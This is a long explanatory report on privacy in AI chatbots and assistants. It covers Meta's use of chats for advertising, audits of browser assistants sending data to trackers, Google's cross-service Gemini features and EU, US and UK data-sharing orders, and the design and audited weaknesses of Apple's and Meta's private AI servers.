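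They asked the FTC to open an investigation, suspend the plan in the meantime and publish its findings on Meta's risk assessments. They also wanted it to require companies to get adults' opt-in consent before using their conversations for advertising, and to ban companies from making money from minors' conversations. In 2023 the FTC had proposed a similar ban on Meta profiting from minors' data, but had put the proceedings on hold.

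In its October notice, which predates the letter, Meta argues that many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant, that interactions with AI are one more signal for doing this, and that users have controls. The ten weeks' notice also weakens the charge of deception, at least for chats after the notice. In the Washington case about Alexa, the judge found no deception where Amazon had disclosed a practice, even if customers had not read about it. The FTC applies a different law, but Meta could make a similar argument. The groups say that a short email and a brief change to a privacy policy do not tell people clearly what is happening.

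The charge of unfairness depends largely on whether people can avoid the harm. They can decline to use Meta AI, and many will think that is enough. But the assistant is built into apps people use to keep in touch with friends and family, and those who find it useful have no setting that stops Meta from using their conversations with it to choose ads.

The argument from the 2020 order is the easiest to test, because the FTC can demand Meta's records and see whether it assessed the risks. The groups do not claim to know that Meta failed to do so. Even if they win on this point, they might not get the opt-in they want, because the order as they describe it requires assessment and safeguards, which a company could provide without asking for consent. When Zoltan checked in December 2026, Meta was still using chats for advertising and offered neither an opt-out nor an opt-in.

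In June 2026, HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026) reported that New York had subpoenaed OpenAI for records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors. The company said it was cooperating.

### Assistants that read the page

Meta and OpenAI use conversations in their own advertising systems, while some smaller AI products pass what people write to outside companies. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues audited nine browser assistants in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a paper presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. These extensions add a chatbot to a web browser so that people can, for example, ask for a summary of the page they are reading. The researchers gave the assistants scripted prompts and recorded the data that left the browser.

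Most of the assistants used models running on servers, and some could start on their own. They often sent the company that made them the full content of the page, sometimes including what the user had typed into a form. They did this even on pages with health records or social security numbers. Someone checking a test result on a hospital's website could therefore share it with that company without asking the assistant anything.

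Some of the assistants also shared users' prompts and identifiers with third-party trackers such as Google Analytics, which website owners use to measure their visitors. An identifier lets a tracker link a prompt to other activity in the same browser. Several assistants inferred a user's age, gender, income or interests and used these to personalise answers on other sites.

This is stronger evidence than a privacy policy, because the researchers observed the data being sent. They could not see what the recipients did with it, so the study does not show that anyone used the prompts for advertising.

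A newer study by IMDEA, a Spanish research institute, suggests that the problem extends beyond browser extensions. It found that six of nine AI chatbots sent trackers the titles of chats or links to them, according to Rijo (2026). Chatbots often write these titles as summaries, so a title such as "Coping with a diabetes diagnosis" would reveal the subject of a conversation even if the tracker received none of its messages. When users rejected cookies, 80.8% of the third-party services stayed active. Spain's data protection authority has asked for a review at EU level.

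## Google: who holds the data, and the orders to share it

When a browser assistant passes prompts to trackers, a person's data spreads to companies they have never dealt with. Google can build a detailed profile without getting data from other companies, because many people search, write emails, store photos and watch videos through one Google account. Regulators in Europe and a court in the United States have ordered Google to share some of its data with rivals.

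### Personal Intelligence

On 14 January 2026 Google launched Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history. Gemini could already fetch information from these services, but Fortune reported that it can now reason across them. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026), the Google vice president responsible for the Gemini app, describes queuing at a tyre shop and asking Gemini for the tyre size of the family's minivan. Gemini suggested all-weather tyres as one option, citing road trips to Oklahoma it had found in Photos. It also read the van's number plate from a photo and searched Gmail to identify the exact model.

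The feature is off by default. Users choose which apps to connect, can disconnect them at any time, and can ask for a reply without personalisation. These terms are stricter than those for Gemini's memory, which is on by default. Google first offered the feature to paying subscribers in the United States and planned to add free accounts and more countries.

Google does not train its models directly on a connected inbox or photo library, but it does train on people's prompts and Gemini's replies, after taking steps to filter out or disguise personal data. Since a reply may repeat a number plate or part of an email, these details could still enter the training data if the filtering misses them.

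Google also argues that the data "already lives at Google", so users do not have to send it anywhere else. This is a fair point against its rivals, because connecting Gmail to ChatGPT gives OpenAI access to emails it did not hold before, whereas Personal Intelligence adds no new data holder. But the use of the data changes, and Nissenbaum wanted to add a sixth parameter to contextual integrity to account for such changes. For example, a clinic emails a patient to confirm an appointment, not to help an assistant plan the patient's holiday. The inbox also contains messages from friends and relatives, who have no say in whether the account holder connects it. In the EU, a platform of Google's size needs the user's consent to combine personal data across its services, but this requirement does not cover those friends and relatives.

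### What joining the records adds

Combining records from different services can reveal things that no single service shows, even if Google collects nothing new. Suppose that 1% of account holders are going through a separation. Searches for a divorce lawyer might be five times as common among them as among everyone else, emails about renting a one-bedroom flat six times as common, and a sudden lack of photos of a partner four times as common. Each signal alone raises the probability of a separation from 1% to between 4% and 6%. If the signals are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 120, from 1:99 to 120:99, which is a probability of about 55%. Real signals overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above the probability based on any one service.

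Joining data can also produce confident mistakes. Woodward warns that Gemini may struggle with relationship changes such as divorces, and may misread a user's interests. For example, it could conclude from hundreds of photos at a golf course that the user loves golf, when they go there to watch their son play. Users can correct Gemini, but only after they notice the error.

Google has trained Gemini to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive data such as health. Gemini will still discuss these subjects if asked, and it cannot always detect when someone other than the user is asking. Fortune noted that anyone who breaks into a Google account could get information gathered from several services. An intruder could already read the emails and look at the photos, but would have had to search through years of them. An assistant that reasons across them could answer a question such as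 "what is this person hiding?" in a few seconds.

### How concentrated the market is

Fortune also noted that rivals may find Google's data advantage hard to match. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, considered this problem in *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), an advisory opinion on AI agents in which it accuses no company of breaking the law. According to PPC Land, the authority put the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at more than 84% of the global AI agent sector in May 2026.

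That figure comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps. PPC Land does not specify whether the figure counts users, downloads or something else, so it is safest to treat it as a rough measure of how few companies dominate. It also measures market share, not how much personal data each company holds. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini leaves a profile with each, and no measure of the chatbot market includes what Google knows from Search and Gmail.

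The authority found that building an AI agent has become fairly easy, because a newcomer can pay to use another company's model or download an open one. Attracting enough users is much harder, and the authority gave three reasons.

Defaults help companies that already have users. Microsoft has put Copilot into Office 365, Google has put Gemini into Android, and Meta has put its assistant into WhatsApp, so people come across these assistants without looking for them. Established companies also have more data and can combine records of how people use their products with material from partners such as news publishers. Those with a search engine are better at finding relevant documents. Running costs are the remaining obstacle, because each reply costs money no matter how many the company has already produced. The authority cited an estimate from the consultancy EY that an agent's multi-step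 task cost $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single response in 2023. The two figures are for different tasks, but they show why a company that cannot yet charge its users might run out of money as it grows.

### The loop from users to data to quality

Google's position in search is older and stronger than its position in chatbots. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a Q&A about one of its orders, puts Google's share of search in Europe at more than 90%. The Commission theorises that a feedback loop sustains this share. A search engine records what people search for, which results it shows them and what they do next. It uses those records to improve its results, which attracts more users, who produce more records.

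Much of this record consists of implicit signals. If people who type "jaguar" mostly click on pages about cars, a search engine can rank those pages higher. If people often follow one query with a similar one without clicking on anything, the second query is probably a good suggestion for the next person. A rival can also learn from Google's records which pages are worth adding to its own index.

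The strength of the loop depends on whether more data keeps making a search engine better. Suppose an engine uses clicks to estimate what share of people prefer one of two results. If the true share is about half, the standard error is roughly 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of clicks. Google has about 90% of searches worldwide and Microsoft's Bing about 5%, so Google gets about 18 clicks for each one Bing gets.

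| Query | Clicks on Bing | Error | Clicks on Google | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 5,000 | 0.7 points | 90,000 | 0.2 points |
| Rare | 5 | 22 points | 90 | 5 points |

Google's extra 85,000 clicks make almost no practical difference for the common query. Extra viewing history also did little to improve Hu and colleagues' television recommendations, though that may be because people shared televisions. For the rare query, Google can tell which result people prefer, but Bing hardly can.

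More data on any one query therefore brings diminishing returns, but rare queries keep arriving. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), an article on its competition law blog, reports that about 15% of the searches Google receives each day are new to it. The article also cites a study by Schaefer and Sapi, who found that a search engine with more comprehensive data about its users needs fewer interactions to reach a given quality. This suggests that user profiles and query records reinforce each other, which would favour Google over a search engine that keeps no profiles.

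Data may also not be the main reason people stay with Google. EU law requires choice screens on which people pick their search engine and browser. A study cited by KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, found that these screens reduced the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%. People may have kept Google because it is better or out of habit, and giving rivals more data addresses only the first reason.

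### What each remedy moves

The remedies differ in whose data moves and who decides that it should.

| Remedy | What moves | Who sets it in motion |
|---|---|---|
| EU order on search data | Anonymised searches and clicks from Google's users in general | A search engine or chatbot that qualifies |
| US search remedy | Parts of Google's search index, data on how users interact with results, and search results | A qualifying competitor |
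| UK portability rule | One person's own search data | That person |
| EU measures on Android and WhatsApp | No stored data, only access for rival assistants | The user or the rival company |
| Memory import | What one chatbot reports that it remembers about a person | That person |

Nothing in the orders requires Google to hand over the profile it has inferred about anyone, or to delete it.

### The EU order on search data

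The European Commission issued two binding orders to Google on 16 July 2026 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law that regulates the largest platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must start sharing search data with rivals in January 2027. Both traditional search engines and AI chatbots that can search the web are eligible to receive the data.

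Google already had a duty to share the data, and had opened a licensing programme in March 2024, the day before that duty took effect. PPC Land, which examined the Commission's reasons for the order, reports that only one company bought a licence, and that it bought only a small sample. The data were on average four and a half months old, and a full quarterly set cost a smaller company about €3.3 million. The main complaint was that Google's anonymisation had removed most of what rivals needed.

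That method was a frequency threshold. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. The idea is that a query typed by many people cannot identify any one of them.

Suppose 1,000 people each make one search. 400 type "weather cork", 200 type "flu symptoms", 50 type "cork bus strike", and the other 350 each type something unique. A threshold of 30 keeps the three popular queries and drops the other 350, which removes 35% of the searches but 99% of the different queries. Google's real threshold had a similar effect, removing 30% to 40% of searches and 90% to 100% of different queries. The lost queries are the rare ones, for which a smaller search engine has the least data of its own.

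The Commission's replacement counts how many users have searched for each part of a query, rather than for the whole query. Software first picks out names, addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and similar details, then splits the rest into single words. Each part goes on an approved list if more than 50 signed-in users in the European Economic Area have included it in a query over 13 months. Google must release a query only if every part is on the list and the query is not among roughly the longest 5% of distinct queries in its language.

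| Query | People who typed exactly this | Google's threshold | Commission's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| weather cork | 400 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| vegan bakery cork station | 1 | Drops it | Keeps it |
| who called me 021 555 0142 | 1 | Drops it | Drops it, because of the phone number |

The Commission calculated that this method removes only 10% to 20% of distinct queries. Google must also delete usernames, internet addresses and exact times, and may link at most three related searches by the same person. The remaining details about each search are its language, location and device type, and at least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day with the same combination. If fewer did, Google must replace the region with the whole country, and if the group is still too small, drop the search.

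Rivals that receive the data must keep it apart from their other records, delete it after 13 months, and make no attempt to identify anyone. They may use it to improve search, including the search function of a chatbot, but not to train a general-purpose AI model, profile consumers or choose advertisements. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive any data and at least once a year afterwards.

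### Google's privacy objection

Google argues in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that the order would expose people's private searches to unfamiliar companies without adequate anonymisation and without users' knowledge or consent. *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google executive Nick Fox, who warned that people ask Google things they would not ask a spouse or a doctor, and that hackers could steal these questions once they leave Google's data centres.

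Google told journalists that its security team had run an attack on the draft the Commission published in April. The team needed less than two hours to link individual queries to named people, and in some cases to sensitive details such as a pregnancy.

The Commission replied that the exercise lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power. Both accounts can be true, because the engineers could have identified a few people quickly during a long project. The more important criticism is that Google chose worst cases. It did not show that an attacker could pick a particular person and find their searches, identify the author of a typical search, or identify people in large numbers. Its engineers also worked without the security controls and monitoring that the contracts impose on rivals.

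The Commission asked two outside experts to test whether an attacker could reassemble one person's searches, which is how journalists identified people in search records that AOL published in 2006. Among 1,000 queries, the experts' method grouped searches on similar topics correctly as little as 10% of the time, and did little better than guessing on unrelated topics. But Google found an error in their report. The success rate for very similar queries in a group of 5,000 was about 50%, not 20%. An attacker would therefore have a fair chance of linking several searches about one illness, but much less chance of connecting the illness to the same person's job or home town.

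A query made up entirely of common words can still point to one person, as Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* notes, and more testing would not remove this weakness. If the only vet in a small town searches for "sell vet practice debts" and the town's name, every word could pass the threshold, and any neighbour who saw the query could guess who had typed it. The group of 1,000 users hides the searcher's language, location and device, but not what they wrote. Similarly, an unusual combination of ordinary films was enough to identify a subscriber from Netflix's ratings.

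Google and the Commission also disagree about the law. Google holds that anonymisation must make identification practically impossible before the data leave its servers, as the GDPR requires, and that no contract can make up for weaker anonymisation. The Commission argues that technical measures need only reduce the risk of identification to a low level, and that contracts and audits then make it insignificant. It also holds that the DMA protects the people who search, not the people they search for. A search for the footballer Kylian Mbappé can therefore stay in the data, although the GDPR still governs how rivals handle his name.

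The Wolters Kluwer commentary agrees with Google on the legal standard but describes the final order as much safer than the draft. The Commission raised the minimum group size from 50 users to 1,000 and required rivals to keep the data in a separate system. The commentary leaves open whether these changes are enough to satisfy the GDPR.

Google has a commercial interest in keeping the data. The Commission found that Google had contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation and had paid several respondents to take part. That is a reason to give little weight to the number of objections, but it does not make the example of the vet any less troubling. Fox's description of how private searches are applies even more to Google's own records, because Google can link a search to an account, an exact time and years of earlier searches. Rivals will receive none of these, but the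 order adds more places from which somebody could steal a search.

The order could also strengthen companies that are already large. OpenAI is among the likely recipients, and *Rolling with the Punches* warned that giving chatbots access might widen their lead over traditional search engines. The Commission has limited the price to the cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, though Google may charge the largest recipients more. Google has a strong incentive to delay because sharing the data will earn it little and help its competitors.

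Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September 2026. It also asked the court to suspend the orders during the appeal, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Unless the court suspends them, the January deadline stands.

### The US search remedy

An American court imposed a similar remedy under antitrust law. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Officially Appeals Search Monopoly Ruling* reports that in September 2025 he ordered Google to give competitors some of its index data and data on how users interact with results, and to supply them with search results. According to PPC Land, he excluded advertising data and included privacy safeguards.

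Google filed its notice of appeal in January 2026 and asked the court to pause the data sharing during the appeal, arguing that the sharing would put Americans' privacy at risk (Mulholland, 2026, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*). In a later brief, Google added that AI companies had succeeded "without any need to free-ride on Google's success" (quoted in MacRumors, 2026, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling*).

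ChatGPT gives that argument some support, since it became one of the most widely used products in the world while Google kept its lead in search. The European Commission answers that other companies' chatbots have excellent language models but are worse than Google's at finding things on the web, because Google can learn from its search records. Both could be right, in which case the data would matter more for a chatbot that answers questions about today's news than for one that drafts letters.

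### Portability in the UK

Data portability lets a person take their own data to another service. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed a data portability rule for Google in January 2026 and made it binding on 17 June in its *Data Portability Conduct Requirement* (2026). The rule took effect three months later. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must provide free tools that let a company collect a person's search data if that person authorises it. Google already offered such tools voluntarily in Britain and had to in the EU, so the rule mainly prevents it from withdrawing them.

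The rule covers what people typed into Google Search and what they did there while signed in. It does not cover derived or inferred data, which the CMA describes as information that Google creates from the user's data, such as a user profile. One business asked the CMA to include this data, but the CMA refused because it wanted to match the EU's rules, which do not go that far.

In practice, a person can move their implicit signals to another company, but not the conclusions Google has drawn from them. The company that receives the signals can draw its own conclusions, perhaps with a better model. The person never sees Google's conclusions, so they cannot compare the two.

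Portability can also spread data more widely. The CMA expects some people to use it to sell access to data such as their search history. Companies that collect such data complained that the yellow warning sign on Google's consent screen puts people off, but the CMA did not ask Google to remove it. Google benefits when people are discouraged from leaving, but people arguably should see a warning before they give a discount app years of searches.

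### Opening Android and WhatsApp

The Commission's other July order concerns Android, which about 60% of EU phone users have. From July 2027, people will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, as they can with "Hey Google", and have it book a taxi, suggest replies in chat apps or answer questions about a place they recently visited. Google objects that this gives outside apps powerful permissions without the checks that phone makers now carry out. The Commission says the order includes safeguards for privacy and security.

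The order weakens the advantage of being the default, but assistants still need just as much data. For example, an assistant has to read a chat to suggest a reply. Someone who picks a rival they trust more than Google could be better off, but trying four assistants may create four new profiles of them.

The Commission has also acted on defaults at Meta. In January 2026, Meta shut rival chatbots out of the WhatsApp interface for businesses, leaving its own assistant as the only one on the service. It later offered to let them back in for a fee, but in April the Commission found that the fee had the same practical effect as the ban. By June the Commission had ordered Meta to restore access while its investigation continues, PPC Land reports. Such interim measures are meant to prevent harm that a final decision might come too late to repair.

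### Carrying a memory to another chatbot

Chatbots present a different problem, because people often stay with one for what it remembers about them. The French authority called on the industry to let people switch AI agents "without any significant loss of information or functionality". In March 2026 Anthropic and Google each introduced a way to import memories from another chatbot, into Claude and Gemini respectively.

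The new service supplies a prompt that asks a chatbot to write down everything it remembers about the user. The user pastes the prompt into the old chatbot and copies the answer into the new one, which saves it as memories. This works only if the old chatbot answers the prompt. Google also accepts an uploaded archive of past chats. At launch, it did not offer its import tools in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK.

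When a user moves to a new chatbot by pasting in a summary from the old one, only what the old chatbot writes in that summary is transferred. ChatGPT's memory page left out many details that Jarin and colleagues could draw out with direct questions, and a single request for a summary could easily miss some too. The summary also loses the link between each memory and the conversation it came from. If ChatGPT inferred from one request that someone was learning French, Claude receives that as a plain statement and cannot tell that it was a guess. The user can, however, read and correct the text before passing it on, which is more than the British or European portability rules allow for an inferred profile.

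Importing a profile only copies it, so two companies hold it, each under its own rules, unless the user also deletes their memories and chats from the old service. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude for that reason but leaves the old account unchanged still has memories stored at OpenAI. If they later ask ChatGPT a question with ad personalisation on, OpenAI can use those memories to choose the advertisement below the answer.

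## Apple and Meta: AI servers designed so that the company cannot read requests

Moving from ChatGPT to Claude changes which company holds a person's conversations, but either company can read them. Users have to trust the company's promises about who looks and for how long. Apple and Meta have built AI servers meant to stop anyone, including their own staff, from reading users' requests. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Meta's Private Processing started in 2025 with WhatsApp features such as message summaries. In May 2026 Meta extended it to Incognito Chat, a private mode of its assistant Meta AI.

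### Why a promise may not be enough

Temporary chats stay out of a chatbot's memory, but the company still receives them in readable form. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for up to 72 hours and OpenAI keeps temporary ChatGPT chats for up to 30 days, according to *Meta ai incognito chats* (2026). Privacy law scholars Christakis and Swire (2026) point out in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* that during that time the company can check a chat for safety problems and a court can demand it.

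A company can also break its promise without intending to. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how a software update could start logging requests, an engineer repairing a server during an outage could copy users' data, and a criminal with an administrator's password could read whatever the administrator can. Outsiders would not notice, because they cannot tell which software a company's servers are running.

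A court can order a company to keep data it has promised to delete. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted but not those of enterprise customers. The newspaper was looking for evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. OpenAI could stop keeping new logs on 26 September 2025 but had to retain those it had already saved. In November Wang ordered it to give the publishers' lawyers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case, but district judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

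The people whose chats were in the sample had no part in the lawsuit. The text of a chat can identify someone even if it doesn't include their name, as can the searches that Google has been ordered to share.

### How a phone can check a server

End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp uses for messages between people, prevents the company from reading them because only the two phones have the keys. It cannot protect a chat with an AI in the same way, because the model runs on the company's servers, where the question has to be decrypted before the model can answer it. Apple and Meta therefore encrypt the question so that only an isolated part of the server can decrypt it.

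This isolated part is called a trusted execution environment. In Meta's system, an AMD processor encrypts the memory of one virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) with a key that stays inside the chip. The server's main operating system and an administrator logged in to it should see only scrambled data. Nvidia's graphics chips, which run the language model, have a similar protected mode.

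Isolation does not protect messages if the software inside the virtual machine saves copies of them, so the phone uses attestation to check which software is running. When the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs this fingerprint with a key that AMD has certified. The phone checks the signature and checks that an outside company has recorded the fingerprint in a log of published software. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.

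The signed report also includes a hash of the encryption key for this connection, so an attacker cannot attach a genuine report to a different server. It includes a random number the phone has just sent, so nobody can reuse an old report.

### One question to Meta AI

Suppose someone asks in an Incognito Chat whether they can drink alcohol while taking an antidepressant. According to Meta's technical description, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), the request goes through the following steps.

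The phone first gets an anonymous credential, which shows that the phone is running a genuine copy of WhatsApp but not whose phone it is. The phone then requests a connection through a relay run by Fastly, an independent network company. Fastly sees the phone's internet address but cannot decrypt the request. Meta's gateway can decrypt the outer layer and check the credential, but it does not see the address, so it picks a server without knowing who sent the request.

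The server sends its attestation report, and the phone checks it against a log kept by Cloudflare, another network company. The phone and the protected environment then agree on a temporary key that nobody else has, and the phone encrypts the question with it. Inside the environment, the software decrypts the question, the model writes an answer, and the software encrypts it and sends it back.

The environment has no database and deletes the conversation from its memory after each request, so the phone has to resend the whole conversation with each follow-up question. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and clears the conversation, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026).

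Hiding the sender's identity makes it harder to spy on a chosen person. Suppose an attacker has broken into one in every 1,000 servers. If the gateway assigns servers at random, each of a person's sessions has a 0.1% chance of reaching a compromised server, and the chance that at least one of 100 sessions does is about 9.5%. The attacker would capture a thousandth of all conversations but would have to break into most of the servers to be fairly sure of capturing a particular conversation.

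Meta's October update describes an exception for some features. Once the gateway has picked a server, the phone may connect through Meta's own network, which can show Meta the phone's internet address. Meta argues that it cannot use the address to steer anyone to a compromised server, because the gateway has already picked one at random. But Meta could learn who is using the feature and when. It does not specify which features work this way.

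### How Apple's system differs

Software on Apple devices determines whether an AI request needs the cloud. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Macs and iPhones to see how it does this. In the version of macOS they tested, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the Mac, while summarising a text or suggesting a reply to an email used the cloud. The device did not show the user whether a request had gone to the cloud, and it had no setting to keep all requests local.

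Apple has to know that a request comes from an eligible device without learning which one. It uses blind signatures, which let it sign something without seeing it. Apple publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The device chooses a token m and a random number r, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N.

Device sends: m × r^e

Apple signs it by raising it to the power d: (m × r^e)^d = m^d × r

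Device divides by r and keeps: m^d

A small example uses N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with the token m = 5 and r = 2. The device multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends Apple the remainder, 7. Apple signs the 7 and returns 28, which the device divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can confirm that Apple signed the token, because 14³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 5. Apple later sees only the 5 and the 14, and it cannot connect them to the 7 it signed without knowing r. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

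The device uses this technique to get a long-lasting credential, then exchanges it for a batch of single-use tokens. Each request carries one of these tokens and goes through a relay run by another company.

| | Meta's Private Processing | Apple's Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips | Apple's own chips and, since June 2026, Google Cloud servers with Intel and Nvidia chips |
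| Who chooses the protected server | The user, and WhatsApp shows when it is in use | The device, in the background |
| Who can decrypt a request | One protected environment | A small group of approved servers |
| Record of approved software | A simple log kept by Cloudflare | A log designed to reveal any removed entry |
| Access to the server software | Eligible researchers | Published for anyone to inspect |

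In 2024 Apple stressed that it controlled the whole system. It photographed server components in high resolution before sealing each machine, and had an outside observer monitor the checks when machines arrived at the data centre. The design has changed since Apple rebuilt its assistant Siri on a model based on Google's Gemini. The Next Web (2026) reported that simple requests stay on the device, harder ones go to Apple's servers, and the hardest go to Google Cloud.

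According to *Apple private cloud compute ai siri intelligence wwdc* (2026), Apple can't control the supply chains of Google, Intel and Nvidia. Apple instead keeps a permanent ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the system, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. For parts that could leak user data if compromised, it requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved. This could make secret tampering harder, because Google runs the building, Apple controls the software and other companies make most of the chips. But the system relies on more companies, and Apple planned to add some protections gradually during the summer 2026 preview.

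Google engineers Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) wrote that the platform they built with Apple meets its security goals. Google announced its own version, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models in protected environments on Google's chips. At launch, it supported features on Pixel phones, such as summaries of recordings, but not ordinary conversations in the Gemini app.

### What outsiders can check

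WhatsApp users can turn on reports that list what their phone sent to Private Processing, the reply, and the attestation evidence. The reports are off by default, and few people could interpret the evidence. In practice, most users depend on researchers to examine the software and report any problems.

Dittmar and colleagues confirmed that Apple's devices use the protocol Apple describes. They could not verify that the finished programs match the source code, because Apple publishes only part of the code and outsiders cannot rebuild identical programs from it. The security firm Trail of Bits found in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) that Meta had made progress on the same problem but had not solved it. Meta also keeps its AI models and their standing instructions private, so researchers can see only fingerprints of them.

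TechRepublic reported that in May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of Meta's log and found that 30 had not moved beyond their first entry and ten had not been started. Meta says it updates the base software of its protected environments every week, so a working log should have had many entries. If the log was not working, outsiders had no reliable way to check which software Meta was running, though Secorizon's finding is not evidence that Meta could read anyone's chats.

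Even with a perfect log, users have to trust several companies.

| Who or what | What users rely on |
|---|---|
| AMD and Nvidia | Chips that isolate the data and sign accurate reports |
| Fastly | Not giving Meta the internet addresses it sees |
| Cloudflare | Recording the same software fingerprints for everyone |
| The WhatsApp app | Carrying out the checks and not sending the text anywhere else |

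Meta writes the app, which has the question in readable form before encrypting it. Researchers can examine the app, as Dittmar and colleagues did with Apple's software, but attestation covers only the server.

Meta also commissioned outside audits. The security consultancy NCC Group (2025) reviewed the message summary service but not the work of Fastly, Cloudflare, AMD or Nvidia. According to Christakis and Swire, NCC Group spent 115 person-days on the review and confirmed from the source code that the system stored no messages. Trail of Bits also finished its review in August 2025, nine months before Meta announced Incognito Chat.

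### Known weaknesses

Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's system before launch, eight of them serious. In one case, the server loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the fingerprint. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and phones would still have accepted the server as genuine. In another, the attestation report did not yet include a random number from the phone, so someone who broke into a protected environment once could have saved its report and keys and used them indefinitely on a fake server.

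Other findings concerned whether Meta could identify users. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists weaknesses in how Meta changed the keys for its credentials and relay. A company that gives one phone a unique key can recognise every request made with that key. Phones now get the keys from Fastly, which makes it harder for Meta to single someone out.

Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. Trail of Bits concluded that the approach can work but depends on getting hundreds of details right.

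The weaknesses that Dittmar and colleagues found in Apple's system mostly affect its defences against abuse. They could reuse a "one-time" token two to five times, and Apple's servers did not check the signature on the long-lasting credential. One weakness does affect privacy, because each token includes a value that could show which long-lasting credential it came from. Someone with the token, the value and the credential could tell that several requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by sending all three only to the protected server that handles the request.

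Attacks on the hardware are harder to rule out. Christakis and Swire cite researchers who broke trusted execution environments by inserting a device between the processor and its memory. AMD's memory encryption depends on a fixed key and the memory address, so writing the same value twice to the same address produces the same encrypted data, and someone who watches the memory for long enough can learn from these repetitions. The Nvidia chips that Meta uses do not encrypt their own memory or the links between chips. Meta relies partly on the speed of these links and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them.

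In a side-channel attack, an attacker learns secrets from indirect evidence such as timing. For example, a program can fill a memory cache that it shares with the protected software, wait, and check which of its entries the other software has pushed out. AMD does not promise protection against such attacks, so Meta has to defend against them in its own software. Meta also designed its system to hide how much data goes to the classifiers that look for harmful content, because the amount might reveal whether they had flagged a conversation.

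These attacks require physical access to the server or control of other software on it. Most criminals could not carry them out and would find it much easier to steal an unlocked phone. But the system is supposed to keep out the company that runs it, and Meta's staff have access to Meta's servers. The design prevents casual snooping, leaks from a database of conversations, and a later decision to use old chats for advertising. It offers less protection against a company or government willing to sabotage the servers.

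An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could do the most damage, because a fake server could then produce genuine-looking reports. Meta now logs the identities of approved processors, and phones can check this log, so a key stolen from any other AMD chip should be useless against WhatsApp users.

### What leaves the protected environment

When Meta AI needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search engine. Meta does not attach the user's identity to the query, and it limits each query to 100 characters and each question to five queries. Users can see the queries afterwards or turn web search off. But even a short query can still point to one person, such as a search about selling a vet practice in a small town.

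Users can also report an answer, which sends that part of the conversation to Meta. Screenshots create copies that the system does not protect.

Apple's protection ends when a user chooses to pass a request to an outside service such as ChatGPT, as Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* explains. Apple's servers delete the Siri requests they answer, but OpenAI can read any that the user passes to ChatGPT, and handles them under its own terms.

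Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* also announces Side Chat, which will help people with an existing WhatsApp conversation. The assistant will see what other people wrote, but only the person who asked will see its replies. Private Processing should keep Meta from reading those messages, but the other people will have no say in whether the assistant reads them, as with a connected Gmail inbox. However, WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting can stop people from using Meta AI in a chat.

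### Courts, police and liability

Christakis and Swire argue that a company cannot hand over what it does not have. If Incognito Chat works as described, an order like the one in the New York Times case would produce no conversations. The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* cautioned that nobody had yet tested this in court. A judge might, for example, order Meta to change the software to keep future chats. Phones would reject the changed version unless its fingerprint was in the log, so researchers could notice the change if the log worked and somebody was reading it.

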